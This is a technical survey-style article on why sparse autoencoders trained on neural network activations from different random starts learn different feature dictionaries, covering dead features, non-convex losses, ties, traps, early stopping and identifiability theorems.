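# Initialization dependence in sparse dictionary learning for neural network features

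## Background: sparse dictionaries, sparse autoencoders and where randomness enters

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that represent each item in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large shared set, called the dictionary. These methods learn the dictionary and the weights together, from the data alone. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to research on vision and signal processing, much of it from the 1990s. More recently, researchers who study the internals of neural networks have applied it to activations, the numbers that a network computes at one of its layers for a given input. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reproduce the activations of a larger one with only a few of its own hidden units active at a time.

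An SAE starts training from random weights. Because its training problem is non-convex, two runs on identical data can produce different dictionaries if they start from different weights. Initialization dependence is the part of the outcome that is due to the starting weights. It can be a nuisance or a serious objection to the method, depending on what the dictionary is for.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

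Individual neurons, the coordinates of a network's activation vector, are the obvious units to study, but many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores. This hypothesis holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, a mixture of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) spells out the pigeonhole argument that with more concepts than neurons, some neurons must serve several concepts. The overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present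 in any one input, because two directions interfere only when both are in use.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample in which one neuron can only fire or stay silent, and four equally common kinds of input, which never occur together, each call for a different next word. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on one kind of input and about 0.7 if it fires on two, so the polysemantic neuron does better even though there is no superposition. There is a good case for looking at directions, but nobody has shown that a language model contains one definite set of them for a dictionary to match.

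### The sparse model and the autoencoder

Suppose the hypothesis holds in its simplest form. An activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers then satisfies, up to some noise,

$$x = Dz,$$

where $D$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, $m$ is larger than $d$, and $z$ is a vector of $m$ numbers that are nearly all zero. $D$ is the dictionary, each of its columns is an atom, and $z$ is the sparse code of that input. In the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, $d$ was 512 and $m$ was 4,096. Even with $D$ in hand, finding $z$ looks hopeless, since there are 512 equations and 4,096 unknowns. Only the sparsity of $z$ makes a definite answer possible, and the exact search for it is NP-hard. Dictionary learning has the further difficulty that $D$ is unknown too.

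Classical algorithms search for a code separately for every input. An SAE replaces the search with a single matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity $\sigma$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The vectors $b$ are biases, which training adjusts along with the weights. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects a pattern in the activation, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction added to the reconstruction when that pattern is detected. From here on, a feature is one hidden unit together with those two vectors, and the dictionary is the decoder matrix. Bricken and colleagues preferred this shortcut to the classical algorithms partly because it scales to billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger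 search might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot access.

In the original version, training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the activations and so pushes most of them to zero. Counting the nonzero entries would be more direct, but the count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so it can't guide gradient-based training. The L1 penalty can be reduced without making $z$ any sparser, because halving every entry of $z$ and doubling the length of every atom halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The standard recipe prevents this by holding every decoder column at length one.

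The variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on an L1 penalty for further sparsity, but the penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. The TopK SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and drops the penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead, keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across $n$ inputs. In its experiments, some inputs used one feature and others more than eighty. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so an input's code no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK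 and JumpReLU as the state of the art, and according to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline.

### Dead features

A feature that never or almost never activates is called dead. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated for ten million tokens (the word-pieces of a text). Dead features tend to stay dead, because the gradient of the reconstruction error reaches a feature's encoder weights only through inputs that activate the feature. If no input activates it, its encoder weights receive no correction.

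Dead features can waste most of a large dictionary's capacity. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no countermeasures. Two changes accounted for most of the reduction they achieved. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature at first detects the same direction it writes, and they added an auxiliary loss that uses dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, 7% of the features were dead in a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4. Bricken and colleagues had used a cruder method, resetting dead features at four points in training and pointing each at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

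Some features are dead before the first training step, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed. At the start the biases are zero, and the number that enters feature $i$'s nonlinearity splits into two parts,

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder vector and $\mu$ the average activation. The term $w_i \cdot \mu$ is the same for every input. In some networks it dominates, because a few coordinates carry large, nearly constant values. Imagine a coordinate stuck near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature whose random initial weight on that coordinate is +0.01 gets a constant push of +10 and fires on everything. With a weight of −0.01 it never fires at all. Identical SAE settings gave almost no dead features on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3,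 a model that predicts protein structures.

In this crude form of initialization dependence, the sign of one random number determines whether a feature is dead. Simon and colleagues largely fixed the problem on AlphaFold3 by subtracting the mean from the activations beforehand, which cut the share of features dead at initialization from 98% to under 5%. This effect probably explains little of the disagreement between SAEs on language models, though, because they could train an SAE with no dead features on every language model they tried.

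### Why runs need matching before comparison

Anyone who wants to compare two runs meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with training: the features of an SAE have no natural order. Take a toy SAE with two-dimensional activations, three features, ReLU, no biases, and an encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder

$$W_{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -0.6 \\ 0 & 1 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

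For the input $x = (2, 0)$ the encoder computes 2, 0 and −1.2. ReLU turns this into $z = (2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2 \cdot (1, 0) = (2, 0)$. Now move the third feature to the front, taking its encoder row and its decoder column along:

$$W'_{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 1 & 0 \\ -0.8 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The same input gives $z' = (0, 2, 0)$ and the same output, $(2, 0)$. The outputs also match for every other input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The L1 penalty and the choice of the $k$ largest activations do not depend on order either. Comparing the two dictionaries column by column gives cosine similarities of −0.6, 0 and −0.8, which makes the two runs look unrelated. When each column is paired with its counterpart, all three similarities are 1.

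For any permutation matrix $P$, replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $PW_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ by $Pb_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ by $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$ leaves the function unchanged, so $m$ features can be ordered in $m!$ equivalent ways. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, make this argument with a "shuffled" copy of a trained SAE. They add that requiring decoder columns to have unit length removes another harmless difference, since a ReLU network also computes the same function if a unit's encoder weights and bias are scaled up and its decoder column is scaled down by the same factor. Features can still be reordered under this requirement, so any comparison of dictionaries has to match their features first.

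### What differs between two runs

A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. "Trained with a different seed" is ambiguous, because training an SAE involves random choices in more than one place.

The initial weights are one source of randomness. Bricken and colleagues drew theirs from the default distribution of a standard software library. Gao and colleagues tied the encoder to the decoder at initialization, so the decoder's random directions also determine the encoder's. The order of the data is another source. Training updates the weights after each batch, so a different order gives a different path from the same start. Resetting dead features can add more randomness during training. Bricken and colleagues, for example, picked the inputs for their resets at random, favouring those with high loss.

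An experimenter has to vary these sources of randomness one at a time to measure how much each contributes. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026), a study of autoencoders on a physical model of magnetism, does this by using separate seeds for the weights and the batches. *SALVE* (2025) reports ten autoencoders that each learned a distinct set of features, but the initial weights and the shuffling of the data changed together, so the effect can't be attributed to either one. Paulo and Belrose gave every run the same data in the same order and changed only the initial weights, as did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Differences between runs in these two studies therefore come from initialization alone.

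A shared seed can mislead by making features from different SAEs match better than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection with good results, and Paulo and Belrose think those results likely depended on the shared seed.

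The choice of training data is another source of variation. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same feature in the reference SAE. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, 2% of features were shared at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, even though the reconstructions at 50 million were very close to those of the reference. How the activations were selected also mattered. Choosing them for geometric spread instead of at random raised their average length by as much as 29%, which amounts to training on a different distribution.

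Two of the three example feature pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, from a ReLU SAE, have the same index in both dictionaries. Since the order of features is arbitrary, this would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights. If they did, the overlap figures show the effect of changing only the data, and independent starts might well lower the overlap.

Their theorem is useful as a checklist. It concerns an SAE trained on all the data and another trained on a random fraction, and it guarantees that the two approach the same features, up to order, as the data grow, provided that four conditions hold:

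- both runs aim at the same expected loss;
- the loss measured on each sample approaches that expected loss;
- training gets close to the minimum;
- every minimizer has the same features, up to order.

The last condition is identifiability, meaning that the data determine the dictionary. Extra data help with sampling error, but they do not by themselves keep an optimizer out of a poor local solution or make the answer unique where several dictionaries fit equally well. The theorem assumes its conditions and does not show that an SAE on a real language model meets them.

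### Why the difference matters

Bricken and colleagues list uses for features, including monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature and changing the network's behaviour by changing a feature's value. Someone who explains a model's answer by pointing to a feature would like to find that feature again after retraining the SAE. If the feature does not reappear, its direction may still steer the model and the explanation may still be useful, but the explanation partly describes one training run.

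The other worry is that a single run misses features. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify safety properties, such as that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose found only 30% of features in common between two SAEs on Llama 3 8B. They also looked at features in a smaller model that one run found and another missed, and many of these had clear explanations. A safety audit that relies on one dictionary has the same gap, which can't be detected from that dictionary alone.

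Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Retraining with another seed makes part of this question testable, namely whether a feature that appears at the end of training comes from the model, the data the researchers happened to use, or the path the optimization took.

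## Why different starting points can lead to different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their runs to the non-convexity of the SAE loss, which gives it many local optima. Under that explanation, the two dictionaries may have equal loss, at least one run may be stuck at a worse solution, or training may have stopped while the dictionaries were still changing. More training helps only in the last case, and a better optimizer may free a stuck run, but neither gives a reason to prefer one of two dictionaries with equal loss.

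### The shape of the loss

A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is at most the average of its values at those points. On a convex function, moving downhill leads toward the lowest value from any start. The reconstruction error of an SAE is convex in the decoder as long as the encoder stays fixed. A fixed encoder gives every input a fixed code $z$, so the reconstruction is linear in the decoder's entries, and fitting the decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem. (Holding decoder columns at length one spoils this somewhat, because the point halfway between two different unit vectors is shorter than one.)

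The encoder is harder, because it also determines which features fire. Take the smallest possible case: one hidden unit, an input that always equals 1, a decoder weight of 1 and an encoder weight $w$. The loss is

$$\big(1 - \max(0, w)\big)^2 .$$

For positive $w$, the loss is a parabola with its minimum at $w = 1$. For negative $w$, the unit outputs zero and the loss is always 1. A run that starts at 0.1 therefore reaches the minimum, while one that starts at −0.1 never moves. The loss is convex on each side of zero but not across it. Since the loss is 1 at $w = -1$ and 0 at $w = 1$, convexity would require it to be at most 0.5 at $w = 0$, but it is 1 there.

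Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the general version. They divide the possible encoders into regions within which each true feature activates a fixed set of units. Inside a region, the activations are linear in the encoder's weights, so the squared error is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. They call the loss piecewise biconvex because, within each region, it is convex in the encoder and the decoder separately. Their proof uses an idealized loss, but the same argument works for the ordinary loss if each region fixes the active units for every training input. The number of regions is enormous. Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up has a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active, which allows more than $10^{180}$ active sets for a single input.

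Ordinary neural networks have a similar structure. *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* (2016) showed that even a single ReLU neuron trained on squared error can have arbitrarily poor local minima.

The loss is not convex in the encoder and decoder together, as reordering the features shows. Suppose the activations are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a ReLU SAE with two units has the identity matrix as both encoder and decoder, so its loss is zero. Swapping the two units gives another SAE with zero loss. Halfway between the two SAEs, every weight is 0.5, both inputs are reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), and the summed squared error is 1. This non-convexity is harmless because the two SAEs contain the same features, so non-convexity alone doesn't explain why the features differ.

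### Two true features and two starts

A small example from Tang and colleagues shows how the choice between two starting points can matter. The true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they never occur together. The SAE has two hidden units and no biases. It applies ReLU and then keeps only the larger activation (Top-1). The loss is the sum of the squared errors on the two inputs, weighted equally.

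Start A has encoder rows (1, 1) and (−0.1, −0.1). On either input, the first unit computes 1 and the second computes −0.1, so the second unit is dead from the start and stays dead. All reconstructions must then lie on the line through the first unit's decoder column. Let $u = (u_1, u_2)$ be the unit vector along this line. The closest points on the line leave squared errors of $1 - u_1^2$ and $1 - u_2^2$. Since $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = 1$, these errors always add up to 1, so training cannot bring the loss below 1.

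Start B has encoder rows (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1), so the first unit fires only on (1, 0) and the second only on (0, 1). Training moves each decoder column to its single target, the loss reaches 0, and the dictionary consists of the two true features.

The data were identical, free of noise and complete, so the difference comes entirely from the starting weights. In start A they also determine which wrong answer training reaches. Let the live unit's encoder row and decoder column both equal $u$, with both entries positive so that the unit fires on both inputs. The SAE then computes $uu^{\top}x$, and its loss is

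$$\|(1,0) - u_1 u\|^2 + \|(0,1) - u_2 u\|^2 = (1 - u_1^2) + (1 - u_2^2) = 1 .$$

Every such $u$ gives the same loss, so the equally bad mixtures form a quarter-circle. If the row and column both start at (1, 1), small gradient steps change only their length, and they end at (0.71, 0.71). The SAE then returns (0.5, 0.5) for both inputs. If they start at (2, 1), they end at (0.89, 0.45), and the SAE returns (0.8, 0.4) for the first input and (0.4, 0.2) for the second. A researcher who saw only these two runs would find different dictionaries with equal losses, and could not tell from them that a loss of 0 was possible.

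### Ties: different dictionaries with equal loss

A tie can also occur at the lowest possible loss. Keep the two true features, but give the SAE four units and ReLU with no limit on how many fire. Let the encoder rows and the decoder columns both be

$$(0.71,\,0.71),\quad (0.71,\,-0.71),\quad (-0.71,\,0.71),\quad (-0.71,\,-0.71).$$

The input (1, 0) activates the first two units at 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to (1, 0). The input (0, 1) is also reconstructed exactly. The loss is zero although no atom points along a true feature, and it stays at zero if all four vectors rotate by the same angle.

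Tang and colleagues state the general condition for the idealized loss that they analyse. With $f_d$ as the direction of true feature $d$ and $n$ as the number of true features, this loss is

$$\tilde{L} = \sum_{d=1}^{n} M_d \,\big\| f_d - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}} f_d) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $M_d$ is the probability that feature $d$ appears alone, multiplied by its mean squared strength. The loss is zero exactly when $f_d = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}} f_d)$ for every $d$. The theorem goes no further than that, but the consequence they draw from it is important. The condition requires every true feature to come out right and places no requirement on the atoms that produce it. With more units than true features it has many solutions, and Tang and colleagues show one for four true features in which the loss is close to zero and the learned directions match none of the four.

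The idealization is severe. The formula has no biases and ignores every input in which two true features occur together. The error from ignoring those inputs is at most

$$n^2 C (1-S)^2 ,$$

where $1-S$ is an upper limit on how often any one feature is active and $C$ is the largest squared error on any input. The theorem allows $1-S$ to be as large as $1/n$, or about one active feature per input. At that value the bound equals $C$, which is no guarantee at all. Shrinking it to a hundredth of $C$ requires about one active feature per ten inputs, so that most inputs contain nothing. SAEs on language models commonly keep dozens of features active at once, and Tang and colleagues list the extreme sparsity among their limitations.

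The idealized loss also leaves out the L1 penalty, which would break the tie in the four-unit example. The turned dictionary codes the input (1, 0) with activations that sum to 1.41, compared with 1 for the true features, so its penalty is higher. A Top-1 rule would exclude the turned dictionary, because a single atom can reproduce (1, 0) only if it points in that direction. This kind of tie requires an SAE that can use more units than the input has true features.

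Different dictionaries may work equally well even when the number of active features is strictly limited. Gerasimov and colleagues generated synthetic data from 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in generic directions and 20 crowded into a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 generic features almost every time. A feature from the crowded plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, although the runs covered similar planes. Many sets of directions can represent the same plane, and the seed influences which set a run learns.

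On real activations, near-ties in reconstruction error may matter more than exact ties. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder columns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. This constraint reduced the explained variance by about 6%. This suggests that a dictionary fairly close to a random start can reconstruct activations almost as well as an unconstrained one, and that moving further from the start reduces the error only slightly.

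### Traps: inferior solutions that training cannot leave

Training from start A cannot reach a loss of 0, even though a solution with that loss exists. Tang and colleagues argue that traps like this are pervasive. Their theorem covers assignments that give each true feature to exactly one unit and give at least one unit two or more features. If some encoder can produce such an assignment, then there is a partial minimum with that assignment and a loss above zero. At a partial minimum, changing only the decoder cannot lower the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder within its region. The theorem shares the assumptions of the idealized loss and also requires at least as many units as true features.

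The proof supports a weaker claim than this. It is meant to show that, with the best decoder for a given encoder, the encoder's gradient is zero. The algebra establishes only that the gradient has no component along the encoder row, the direction in which the row gets longer or shorter. The component perpendicular to the row is also zero for orthogonal features of equal importance, as in the example above, but not when their importance differs. Let (1, 0) have $M_1 = 4$ and (0, 1) have $M_2 = 1$, and keep the encoder row (1, 1). The best decoder column is then (0.8, 0.2), the loss is 1.6, and the gradient for the encoder row is (−0.96, 0.96). Its component along (1, 1) is zero, but training will still turn the row toward the more important feature until the row no longer mixes the two and the loss falls to 1.

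Even so, the run does not recover, because the second unit is still dead and the SAE now has one true feature but misses the other. If the two true directions overlap slightly, the atom can remain a mixture even when the features differ in importance, though at a cosine similarity of 0.1 and the same weights of 4 and 1, it ends up within about two degrees of the more heavily weighted feature. Training gets stuck in all these cases, but the result is often a missing feature rather than the blend that the theorem describes.

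A partial minimum does not necessarily trap training. *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (2025), on optimization problems with this two-block structure, notes that partial optimality is weaker than local optimality and that such points can be saddle points, where some change to both blocks together improves the objective. The point in Tang and colleagues' example is a saddle point if the SAE uses only ReLU. Its encoder rows are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and its decoder columns are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). Changing only the second unit's column has no effect because the unit does not fire, and changing only its row has no effect because its column is zero. If both become (0.1, −0.1), however, the unit fires on (1, 0) and improves that reconstruction from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.49), which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.98. Ordinary training starts from random values and updates both matrices at every step,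 so it would be unlikely to settle exactly on such a point.

Top-1 selection blocks this escape. On the input (1, 0), the first unit's activation of 1 exceeds the second unit's 0.1, so the SAE discards the second unit's contribution and the loss stays at 1. Hard selection can therefore turn a saddle into a point where training gets stuck. In start A, small changes provide no escape even without Top-1, because the unit stays inactive after a small change to its row (−0.1, −0.1). Escaping requires something other than the ordinary gradient, such as resetting dead features.

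The theorem also does not establish how often random starts lead to bad solutions. Tang and colleagues tested SAEs with 16,000 units on synthetic data with 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions. Recovery required a cosine similarity above 0.95. From ordinary random starts, TopK SAEs recovered 85% of the true features in the main setting and all of them with $k = 32$, while ReLU SAEs recovered none.

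The ReLU result is hard to interpret because the score compares true features with encoder rows, which the loss can leave loosely determined. For example, in start B, changing the second entry of the first encoder row from −0.1 to −5 would not affect the loss. At least for TopK, though, the bad solutions are evidently avoidable in these data. Tang and colleagues raise the scores somewhat further by tying some features to known directions.

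### Training that stops too early

Two runs that are converging on the same dictionary can still differ when training stops. A flat loss curve is weak evidence that the atoms have settled. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the loss levels off early, while the decoder vectors are still near their starting values. They suggest that SAEs may be in a "lazy" regime, in which small adjustments to many weights remove most of the error without much changing what each feature represents. Atoms that have barely moved still point roughly in their initial directions, which depend on the random seed.

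Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different seeds overlap more as training continues. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of features that almost never reappear in another run fell early on, then levelled off at about 8%. Unfinished training therefore accounts for part of the disagreement between runs, but some remained even after a thousandfold increase in tokens.

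Rare features are the most likely to be only partly learned when training stops. In one of their synthetic datasets, Korznikov and colleagues varied the frequencies of the true features from as high as one input in 16 to as low as about one in 300,000. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features and three other architectures recovered 7–9%, almost all of them frequent ones. Rare features appear in too few inputs to be learned quickly, and learning them reduces the loss very little. It is therefore hard to tell whether SAEs differ on these features because training was too short or because different dictionaries have nearly the same loss.

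### Telling the causes apart

The simplest way to test whether two runs differ because they haven't finished training is to train both for longer. If their dictionaries keep getting more similar, the runs were unfinished. If the similarity levels off, it is more likely that the runs found different but equally good solutions, or that at least one is stuck in a poor local minimum. However, similarity can also seem to level off when the dictionaries are still changing slowly in a nearly flat region of the loss.

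The next step is to compare the full training loss of the two runs, including any sparsity penalty, on the same fresh inputs. If one run's loss stays clearly higher, that run is not at the best solution. Equal losses don't show that either run has found the best solution. For example, the starts (1, 1) and (2, 1) both got stuck at a loss of 1, although a loss of 0 was possible.

With synthetic data, a run that starts at the true dictionary can resolve this. If that run settles at a lower loss than the random starts did, the random starts were trapped. If it stays at the true dictionary with the same loss as theirs, the true dictionary and the ones they found are tied. If it leaves the true dictionary and finds a lower loss elsewhere, a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, and changing the starting point will not fix that.

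In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per input, and gave each SAE the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features, so the data contained enough information to find the dictionary. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. It may have been trapped in a local minimum, or its more flexible limit on active units may have made a different dictionary at least as good. Korznikov and colleagues favour the second explanation, since they credit TopK's success to a hard constraint that leaves less room for alternatives. Starting a BatchTopK SAE at the true features would distinguish between the two explanations.

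For a language model, researchers have no true dictionary to start from, so they don't know the lowest possible loss. The lowest loss anyone has reached is only an upper limit on it. Researchers can therefore expose a trap by finding a dictionary with a lower loss, but they can't prove that two dictionaries tie for the lowest possible loss. Ghosh and colleagues set out four conditions for two runs to agree. A tie violates the identifiability condition, while traps and early stopping violate the condition that training gets close to the minimum.

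The test with synthetic data also depends on the shape of the loss around the true dictionary. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) plotted the squared loss of an autoencoder along a randomly chosen direction through the true dictionary and found that it fell smoothly to a minimum there. This suggests that the true dictionary is a local minimum, which a run could reach if it started close enough. The evidence is limited because at a saddle point with only a few downward directions, a random direction will almost always lead up.

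## When the data determine the dictionary uniquely

Independent runs can reliably produce the same dictionary only if the data determine a single one. This property is called identifiability. Theorems about it usually cover the sparse codes as well, and they count dictionaries as the same if they differ only in the order of their atoms or, where codes may be negative, in the atoms' signs. Most assume the noiseless model $x = Dz$, with at most $k$ nonzero entries in each code $z$. The theorems compare solutions regardless of how they were found, so they do not involve the starting weights.

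### One code for each input

Suppose the dictionary is known, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a code may use at most two of them. The input (1.6, 0.8) then has two codes, because it equals both 1.6 times the first atom plus 0.8 times the second and the first atom plus the third. If a code may use only one atom, each input has at most one code, because no atom is a multiple of another.

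If $z$ and $z'$ are $k$-sparse codes for the same input, then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Codes are therefore unique exactly when every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent, which is called the spark condition. Random directions satisfy it with probability one as long as $2k$ is no larger than the dimension $d$. But the condition doesn't ensure that codes can be recovered from noisy data. Two atoms a thousandth of a degree apart are linearly independent, but a tiny amount of noise is enough to make them indistinguishable.

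Coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity $\mu$ between two atoms, gives a safer test. If $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, then in any set of $2k$ atoms, each atom's overlaps with the others add up to less than its overlap with itself, which forces the set to be linearly independent. The test is very strict. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 768-dimensional activations, with $k = 40$. The test would require a coherence below 0.013, but the Welch bound, a general limit on unit vectors, puts the coherence of any dictionary this size above 0.032. At this size the test fails for every $k$ above 15.

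The restricted isometry property (RIP) is less strict and still has a margin. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for some $\delta$ below 1 and every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. In words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors. Applied to the difference of two codes that both reproduce an input exactly, the left inequality gives $z = z'$. If each code reproduces the input only to within a distance $\varepsilon$, the same inequality gives

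$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}},$$

so small errors allow only small disagreements. The drawback is that nobody can check the property directly at this scale, because 4,096 atoms form more than $10^{169}$ sets of 80.

### One dictionary for all inputs

When the dictionary is unknown too, the inputs have to determine it. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Hillar and Sommer proved that they do if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the inputs are varied enough. The simplest case is $k = 1$, where every input lies on the line through one atom, so one input per atom gives $m$ different lines. Any dictionary with $m$ atoms that represents each input with a single atom must have exactly one atom on each of these lines, so it matches the true dictionary except for the order, lengths and signs of its atoms.

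With $k = 2$, the inputs that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane and those that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in the line through atom 1. If each plane contains enough inputs, any other dictionary that represents every input with two atoms must reproduce the same planes, and their intersections then determine its atoms. The proof for larger $k$ applies the same idea to $k$-dimensional subspaces.

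This argument requires inputs from every combination of $k$ atoms. Hillar and Sommer's main theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ specially constructed inputs, and a version with random coefficients uses $k+1$ inputs per combination. With 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$, there are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ combinations, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. Hillar and Sommer point out that, in experiments, dictionary learning succeeds with less data than their bounds require, so these numbers are partly a result of the method of proof.

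Far less data can suffice if the dictionary is square, with as many atoms as dimensions. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, showed that about $n \log n$ inputs determine a square dictionary of size $n$ when the codes are random and sparse. Each atom's activations across all inputs form a row of numbers. In any other exact factorization, every row is a weighted sum of these true rows, and mixing rows fills in their zeros. If two atoms are each active on a random 10% of inputs, a mixture of their rows is nonzero on about 19%. The true rows are therefore the sparsest. The argument fails for the overcomplete dictionaries of SAEs, because $d$ rows of data can't span $m$ independent rows of activations when $m$ is larger than $d$.

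### When sparsity is a penalty

The results so far assume a cap on the number of active atoms. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) instead looks for the dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. This objective is close to the L1 penalty of a ReLU SAE.

Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rotate both by a small angle $t$. The $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients for the input (1, 0) rises from 1 to about $1 + |t|$, so the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum. Inputs that use both atoms have little effect on this minimum. For example, the norm changes from 3 to about $3 - t$ for (2, 1) and from 3 to about $3 + t$ for (1, 2), and these changes cancel if the two inputs are equally common. The true dictionary can therefore remain a local minimum even when a fair number of inputs are not sparse at all.

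Gribonval and Schnass proved that a square dictionary of $K$ atoms with low enough coherence is, with high probability, a local minimum of this cost once there are about $K \log K$ inputs. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the result to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. This guarantee is much weaker than uniqueness, because descent is sure to find a local minimum only from a good starting point. In Gribonval and Schnass's two-dimensional simulations, the only other minima were typically reorderings and sign changes of the true dictionary. If this held in general, any reasonable descent method would reach the true dictionary from any starting point, but they left open whether it does.

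### From the theorems to a TopK autoencoder

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers the spark condition as an explanation of why SAEs work. If a network's activations mix sparse underlying variables through a matrix that satisfies the condition, sparse coding can recover those variables. But an SAE skips the search that sparse coding performs, so whether the explanation holds also depends on the encoder.

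Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dealt with the encoder by adding a condition to Hillar and Sommer's theorem. They wrote that the training of a TopK SAE "directly optimizes" for what the theorem requires. In the later conference version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they claim only that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if three conditions hold:

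- every code has at most $k$ active features;
- the reconstruction error is zero, or nearly so, on data that contain the varied inputs of the theorem;
- encoding $Dz$ returns $z$, at least approximately, for every code $z$ with $k$ active features.

TopK selection guarantees the first condition for the SAE's own codes, but it does not show that the network combines $k$ directions at a time. If some activations need more than $k$, the second condition fails.

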